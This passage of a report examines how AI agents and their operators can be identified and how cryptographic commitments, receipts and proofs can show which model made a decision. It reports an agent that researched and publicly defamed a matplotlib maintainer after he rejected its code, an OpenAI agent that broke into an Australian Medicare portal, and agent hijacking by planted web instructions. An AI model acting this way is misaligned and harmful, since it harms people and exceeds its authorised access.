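The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on this scheme through its Web Bot Auth group. According to the charter on IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, the group's work covers authenticating agents, but not authenticating the people using them or tracking agents' reputations. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026. The document history of IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the signing scheme only became a working group draft on 1 September.

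The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked the public what information an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how to withdraw an agent's keys. According to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST's demonstration project is still being planned.

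NIST asks how agents might be identified within an organisation. The answers could help a company work out which of its agents deleted a file, and whose instructions that agent was following. They would help an outsider such as Leila only if the company shared what it found.

Other designs try to identify the person behind an agent. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, describes credentials that bind an agent to its owner and record each step of delegation. According to the survey, websites can't simply recognise an agent by its behaviour, because the same instruction can produce different actions each time. Model fingerprinting may suggest which model wrote the review, but not whose agent used that model.

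### From the website's log to the person harmed

Suppose everything works as intended. The agent signed its request, including the text of the review, and the website checked the signature and stored it. Leila still sees only the review. The evidence that could lead her to the operator is spread across other organisations' records:

| What Leila needs to establish | Who has the evidence | How she might get it |
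|---|---|---|
| That the review came in a signed request | The website | By asking, or through a court |
| Which provider's key signed it | The website, and anyone who has the public key | By checking the website's log entry |
| Which account was using the agent | The provider | Probably through a court |
| Who owns the account | The provider, or a login or payment company | Probably through a court |

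Providers replace their keys from time to time and stop publishing the old ones. If the website didn't save the key it used, Leila may be unable to check the signature a year later.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues distinguish between parties that receive an agent's identifier when they deal with it, such as the website, and parties that get the identifier later from records, such as regulators. A person the agent harms without contacting may be in neither group. In the EU, Leila could try an access request, because the review is data about her and the website must give her any available information about the review's source. The website might reply that disclosing this would infringe the reviewer's rights.

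Websites could solve part of this problem themselves. The services website could show next to the review which provider's agent posted it, and add a button that sends a complaint and the identifier to that provider. Leila could then complain to the provider without the website revealing the customer's name to her.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. Any code submission to the project must involve a human who understands the new code. In February 2026, Shambaugh closed a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then looked through his past work, searched for personal information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Some details in the post were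 made up.

Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI agent because it was open about being one. He would have learned nothing new from a notice like the one in Article 50. He didn't know who was running the agent, so he had to publish an appeal for the operator to contact him.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent used OpenClaw, free software that people can run on their own computers. Shambaugh's follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*, says it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

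An identifier issued by a provider works poorly for this arrangement, because no provider ran the whole agent. Each model company might have recognised its own customer, but it would have seen only some of the activity. If the agent had signed its web requests, the signature could have led to an address the operator had set up anonymously.

GitHub, the code-sharing site, was better placed to identify the person behind the agent, because the agent submitted its code, wrote its comments and published its blog there. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that platforms like this will be crucial for identity binding, since they can require it before giving an agent access. GitHub could ask whoever registers an agent's account to prove their identity, and keep the name private unless a court ordered its release.

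The operator's responsibility would remain uncertain even if their name were known. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, but admitted giving the agent little supervision and telling it to respond to comments without asking. Based on evidence that included 59 hours of continuous activity, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

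Authenticated delegation might have narrowed the possibilities a little. A signed permission would show whether the operator had set few limits or the agent had exceeded them, for example by publishing an article about a person when it was allowed only to submit code and answer comments. To find out whether the operator ordered the attack, Shambaugh would still need the messages between the operator and the agent, which the operator controlled.

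### The breach of the Medicare portal

In the second case, the operator was a well-known company with detailed records. The main events come from documents that the Australian government released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal |
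| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal had a security flaw |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved non-public data as well as public statistics. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, but said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

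*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about how long OpenAI took. OpenAI says it found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old test and training runs after another incident. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

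That explanation covers only about the last four weeks. For almost two months before that, OpenAI had the records but had not documented what its agent had done. OpenAI had to examine its own logs and then tell the agency, but nobody had to trace an anonymous operator.

If the agent had signed its requests, the portal's logs might have contained OpenAI's address from 19 June. But someone would still have had to notice a problem before looking there for a name, and Services Australia began investigating only after reading the email. The signing that Staufer and colleagues found is a feature of ChatGPT Agent, a public product, and a company might not use it for internal tests.

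An identifier also mainly helps a website contact the provider, but in this case the provider had to contact the website. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. A duty to report within a few days, along with a monitored address for urgent reports, would have helped the agency more than a signature. This case supports Chan, Wei and colleagues' treatment of incident reporting as separate infrastructure from identification.

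If the agent had reached patients' records, the patients could have learned of it only after OpenAI told Services Australia and the agency told them. They would have depended on an Australian law, not on an identifier they could read themselves. The law requires organisations to notify people when a data breach is likely to cause them serious harm.

### Missing, false and borrowed identifiers

Since only one agent in the Index signed its requests, an unsigned request is very weak evidence that a person sent it. The draft standard makes signing voluntary, and Meunier and Major designed it for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. An operator can abandon one address and start using another. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that services could limit how much visitors without identifiers can do while still giving them access. They add that people who run agents on their own computers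 need an easy way to get identifiers, or such limits would push them towards the large providers.

When a website relies on names alone, a program can easily give a false one. Signatures make it much harder to impersonate a provider whose address the website already knows. They help little with an unfamiliar address, which could belong to a small honest company or to someone who set it up that morning. A website can treat a new address with more caution, but it can't infer much about the owner.

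Borrowed identifiers are the most dangerous for innocent people. An operator might lend an account to someone else, a thief might steal the keys, or an attacker might hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page it reads. The signature would then be genuine and would lead to the agent's usual operator, who may know nothing about the review. Possible signs of borrowing include activity that doesn't fit the account's history, or the same signature on many requests.

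Chan, Kolt and colleagues argue that an identifier should not be the only evidence in an investigation. A falsely accused user may not have the money or expertise to show that the system made a mistake. Leila should treat the person named as someone to question, and ask the provider to preserve its logs of what the agent read and did.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

If an agent showed the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and track it across the internet, much as advertisers track people with cookies. If the agent shops, makes appointments and looks up symptoms, those records could reveal a lot about its user, even without a name. Chan, Kolt and colleagues also worry that governments could force providers to reveal who is behind particular agents, and that services could rank users by their agents' histories and unfairly turn some away.

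*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to admit the agents they want and limit how often those agents visit, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would suit an agent that only reads pages. It would not help Leila, who needs the link to the sender that the design deliberately omits.

The best compromise is probably to ask for more identification when an agent can do more harm. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends concentrating on agents that make large payments or contact people. A bank already has to identify its customers, so asking whose agent is moving the money reduces privacy only slightly.

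Requiring operators to identify themselves is harder to justify when their agents publish something. The review of Leila and the attack on Shambaugh were both speech, and a whistleblower might use an agent to publish evidence against an employer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowing and expose people to harassment. A rule that every post must name its operator would harm those people, and dishonest operators could still avoid it by running their own agents and using false names.

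US courts deal with a similar conflict when someone sues an anonymous internet user. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that the person suing must try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements at issue, and produce enough evidence to support the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. Courts could use the same test to decide when a platform must name an agent's operator. This would protect a whistleblower better than a public register would. But Leila would have to pay for a lawsuit before she knew whether the operator was a dishonest rival or a customer whose agent had confused her with another tutor.

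## Proving which model produced a decision

Suppose the bank answers all of Leila's questions about her job application. It names the product and version, gives her score of 54, and says she lacked experience. She still has only the bank's word for it, because the bank could have used a different model from the one it named or made up the reason afterwards. With cryptography, the bank can prove some of its answers without publishing the model.

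### The bouncer problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that explains its decisions online to a bouncer at a club. Because it is illegal to turn people away for their skin colour, a bouncer who does so will give another reason, such as their shoes.

A company can automate this. It divides the facts about each person into those it is willing to mention and those it wants to hide, and uses both to decide. Then it builds a second model that uses only the facts it is willing to mention and gives the same answer for this one person, and it explains that model instead.

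One person can't detect the lie. She can check that the reason describes her and fits the result, but the company built the second model to pass both tests. Such a model is also easy to find, because the answer is either yes or no, and half of all possible models that use only the permitted facts give the answer the company needs.

Two people may be able to expose a model's use of a hidden fact by comparing their cases. Suppose a club admits everyone under 60 but turns away older people who come in disguise. The bouncer tells a 62-year-old that the disguise is the problem, but then admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise. Le Merrer and Trédan call these two an incoherent pair because they match in every permitted respect but get opposite results. The researchers prove that a model produces such pairs if, and only if, it uses a hidden fact. Without such pairs, the permitted facts alone would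 settle every decision.

Finding a pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on a set of 1,000 German bank customers' records. They then replaced four facts about each test customer (employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the customer was a foreigner) with another customer's. The network's answer changed in 4.25% of cases. At that rate, a tester would need about 107 random pairs for a 99% chance of finding a contradiction. (The paper prints 160, which doesn't follow from its own rate.)

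The researchers could invent customers who differed only in the hidden facts, but rejected applicants would have to find real people whose records matched theirs, perhaps by pooling access requests as the Uber drivers did. They would also need to know which facts the bank claims to use. The argument also works only if a model always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model might score one CV 54 and then 61, so an incoherent pair among applicants to Leila's bank could be due to chance.

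### Simple rules that make a biased system look fair

A company might instead publish a surrogate, a short list of rules that imitates its complicated model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes software that searches for rules that closely match an unfair model's decisions but look considerably fairer. The software found such rules for models trained on real data.

Suppose a lender's model approves 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. A set of simple rules makes the same decision as the model for 184 of these 200 people. The rules would refuse eight men the model approved and approve eight women it refused, so they would approve 62 men and 58 women. The lender could truthfully say that the rules match its model 92% of the time, but anyone judging the model by the rules would see a gap between men's and women's approval rates of four percentage points instead of 20.

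Looking at more decisions may not expose this. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that misleading rules built for one group of complainants could also justify unfair decisions about other people, and could carry over to other models. They suggest measuring how much the apparent unfairness varies among simple models that closely match the real one. A wide range would mean the company could easily have chosen a simple model that made its decisions look fairer.

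### Sealing the model in advance

These deceptions work because nobody outside the company can tell which model made the decision. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes that organisations settle their decision rules before they know whom they will decide about. An ordinary log can't prove that they did, since someone could have edited it. They would instead publish a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope.

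To create a record of its model without revealing it, a company puts the model's file and a long random number through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code. Changing one digit of the model changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. The company publishes the code on a known date and keeps the model and random number secret. If a court later orders the company to hand them over, an expert can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the published code.

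The random number stops people from guessing what the bank committed to. If the bank hashed only its cut-off, 60, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which code matched.

For Leila's application, the commitment would have to cover the vendor's instructions and the bank's cut-off as well as the language model. The bank has no copy of the model, so the developer would have to commit to that part.

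A company can also refuse to open its envelope, or say it has lost the random number. Outsiders would then know that it had misbehaved, but not how. *Accountable Algorithms* suggests that the authorities could punish the company and assume the worst about the contents.

### A receipt for each decision

A commitment doesn't link the model to Leila, so she also needs a receipt for her own decision. Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, describe a suitable exchange, which software would carry out for her:

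1. Leila and the bank generate a random number together.
2. Leila signs her application and the random number, and sends them to the bank.
3. The bank checks her signature, runs the model, and sends back the result with a signed record of the application, the random number and the result.
4. Leila checks the bank's signature, keeps the record, and sends a hash of it to an auditor.

The auditor can't read the application from the hash. The bank can't later deny the result, and Leila can't claim that she sent a different CV. The whole exchange took about 0.23 seconds in the researchers' tests.

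Without the shared random number, the bank could run Leila's CV through the language model ten times and report the lowest score. *Accountable Algorithms* warns of this danger in any decision that involves randomness.

A bank that wanted to hide its use of a model could simply not issue a receipt.

### Finding one receipt among a million

The bank could give Leila a receipt and later show a regulator records that leave it out. A tamper-evident log would make the omission detectable. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes such a log for website certificates, the files browsers use to check that a site is genuine.

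The log's operator hashes every receipt, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, called the root, remains, and then publishes the root.

Suppose the log holds 1,048,576 receipts, which is 2 to the power of 20. To show that Leila's is among them, the operator sends her 20 hashes. She hashes her own receipt, joins the result to the first of the 20, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the next one:

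| Step | Receipts covered by the hash she adds | Receipts covered by her result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |

Together, the 20 hashes cover all 1,048,575 other receipts. If her last result equals the published root, the log contains her receipt exactly as she holds it. The hashes take up only 640 bytes and don't show her anything about the other applicants.

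The operator could still cheat by showing Leila one root and the regulator another, so it has to publish each root where everyone will see the same one. It must also show that each new version of the log contains everything in the previous version.

The plan for certificate logs is that browsers will eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would in effect force issuers to log them all. But a job rejection takes effect whether or not anyone logs it. A legislature could change that by making unlogged rejections invalid, much as French law voids fully automated administrative decisions that don't mention the algorithm.

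*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out an internet standard for logging signed statements about products, and Microsoft documents a service that issues receipts for software. Employers could adapt these designs, although neither was written for decisions about people.

### Proving the calculation

With a receipt in the log, Leila can prove what the bank told her, but not that the committed model produced the 54. She could check this by running the model herself if she had it, but its developer wants to keep it secret.

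A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Accountable Algorithms* proposes that a company make separate cryptographic commitments to the model, the input and the result, then prove that the committed model turns that input into that result. The company could also prove that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's sex were different.

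One widely used method replaces a huge calculation with checks at a few random points. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so the company can express the network's calculation as claims about large sums. In a tiny example, the calculation is 5*x* + 2*y* + 4*xy*, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The bank claims that the four possible values add up to 18.

1. The bank adds the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 but leaves *x* open, which gives 14*x* + 2. Leila tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 2 and 16, which add up to 18.
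2. She picks a random value for *x*, say 7. The formula gives 100, which becomes the next total to check.
3. The bank puts *x* = 7 into the original calculation, which gives 35 + 30*y*. Leila tries *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and gets 35 and 65, which add up to 100.
4. She picks a random value for *y*, say 3. The formula gives 125. She does the original calculation once, with *x* = 7 and *y* = 3, and also gets 125.

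If the bank had falsely claimed a total of 19, the true formula would have failed the first check, so the bank would have had to send a false one. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random *x*. The bank would then have to keep lying until step 4 exposed it. Real systems pick *x* from numbers with more than 70 digits, which makes it practically impossible for the false formula to give the right value by chance.

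The method saves no work with four values. With 30 variables there would be more than a billion values, but Leila would need only 30 rounds and one final calculation.

In this example she had to know the numbers 5, 2 and 4, which stand for the secret model. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains how real systems avoid this. The company uses its commitment to answer the final check and hides the other values behind random numbers. The checker learns the general structure of the network but not its contents.

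A proof of this kind identifies the model by a code, called a commitment, rather than by its product name. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a language model's computation one layer at a time, the checker has to compare the commitment with the model's announced identity. Someone trustworthy must therefore keep a list of which commitment belongs to which model.

### Time and cost

Producing a proof is slow, though checking one is quick. Sanjaya and colleagues split each proof into parts that a computer can work on at the same time. On a machine with 192 processor cores, this cut the time needed to produce a proof for GPT-2, an early language model, from 147.7 seconds to 30.6 seconds, with an input of only 64 tokens (words or parts of words). Running the model without a proof took 0.09 seconds, so the faster proof still took more than 300 times as long.

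*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) give figures for larger models:

| Model | Time to produce a proof | Time to check it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier with 15 million parameters | 20.6 seconds | 0.0008 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | 30.6 seconds | 0.27 seconds | Sanjaya and colleagues |
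| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 2.36 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| A language model with 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes | Not given | *Toward Web 4.0* |

These times come from different methods and computers, so they give only a rough idea of how proving time grows with model size. *Toward Web 4.0* describes another system that takes 2.2 seconds for VGG16 but 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 300-token assessment of Leila would take more than 12 hours, not counting the CV.

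Proving that one of the strongest current models produced a decision takes far more computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that the method needs more research and development before companies can use it with these models, and that none of the four vendors it examined offers it. Credit decisions are a more promising place to start, because a scorecard like the one used to refuse Leila's car loan only adds up a few numbers.

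A company can spend less time on proofs by proving only a sample of its decisions. In Franzese and colleagues' system, the auditor picks the sample after the company has issued its receipts. Averaged over all decisions, the proofs took about 0.005 seconds per decision for a simple statistical model and 9.7 seconds for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters.

Sampling works well against widespread cheating. If the bank secretly used another model for 1% of applicants, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. If it did so for only one applicant in 10,000, the chance would be 3%, so Leila would want the auditor to check her own receipt even if it wasn't in the sample.

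*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers another shortcut, which checks one path through the network instead of the whole calculation. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, and the company needs only milliseconds to prepare the proof. But the proof reveals the part of the model on that path, and a single check could miss a change elsewhere in the model.

### Proving the reason

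A proof can cover the explanation as well as the score. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) makes the bank commit to one model and use it for both. The system uses LIME, a common method of explaining a model's output. The bank creates 300 imaginary applicants similar to the real one, runs the model on them, and finds a simple formula that gives nearly the same answers. The factors with the most weight in that formula become the reasons given for the decision.

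The bank and the applicant both contribute to the random choice of imaginary applicants, so the bank can't pick a convenient set. The bank can also commit to the method's settings in advance, which would stop it from trying several versions of the calculation and sending whichever reasons it liked best. In tests on two credit datasets and one census dataset, the proofs took up to 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, but the neural networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units.

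Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Preventing that would require a proof of how the company trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026), which JPMorgan's AI research group helped prepare, provides such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The paper names credit risk as a use. For now, the company has to run the proof with each checker directly, so it can't publish a single proof for everyone to check.

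### Tests on credit data

No lender or employer appears to have issued such proofs for real decisions yet. The nearest thing to a trial in credit is a demonstration in *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), which used US mortgage applications from 2022. It proved the gap between groups' approval rates under a simple model for 32,768 applications. A computer produced each of the 32 proofs in under four seconds, and the result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap.

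A bank examiner could use this to check a lender's figures without seeing the model or any customer's data. It would not help a refused borrower find out which model scored her, because the proof covers the group as a whole.

Uddin and colleagues also consider secure hardware, a protected part of a chip that runs a program and signs a statement about what it ran. It is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof and easier to set up today. But users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before. For a language model like the one that read Leila's CV, secure hardware is probably more realistic for now.

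### Facts outside the proof

A proof can be valid even when the input is wrong. Leila's lender could prove that its scorecard gave her 150 points, but the proof would not show that the lender had the wrong limit for her card. Franzese and colleagues assume that the input is true and leave it to the law to punish false information. Uddin and colleagues ran into this problem when a special code in the mortgage data acted as an extreme value and distorted their fairness figure. They had to fix it before their proofs were meaningful.

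In the job application, the input was correct but the model misread it. A proof would confirm that the committed model gave Leila's CV a 54, but it would not identify the five months as a mistake.

A proof also cannot rule out that another system influenced the decision. If the recruiter also pasted Leila's CV into a chatbot, the proof about the official product would still be valid. The bank could score everyone with a second product and issue receipts only for the first.

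The proof also covers only the score, so it can't show whether the recruiter read Leila's CV or simply followed the score of 54. With a group proof, the bank could show how many applicants with failing scores its recruiters had advanced, without identifying any of them. That would be evidence of whether the recruiters ever overruled the software, but it would need an honest record of what they did.
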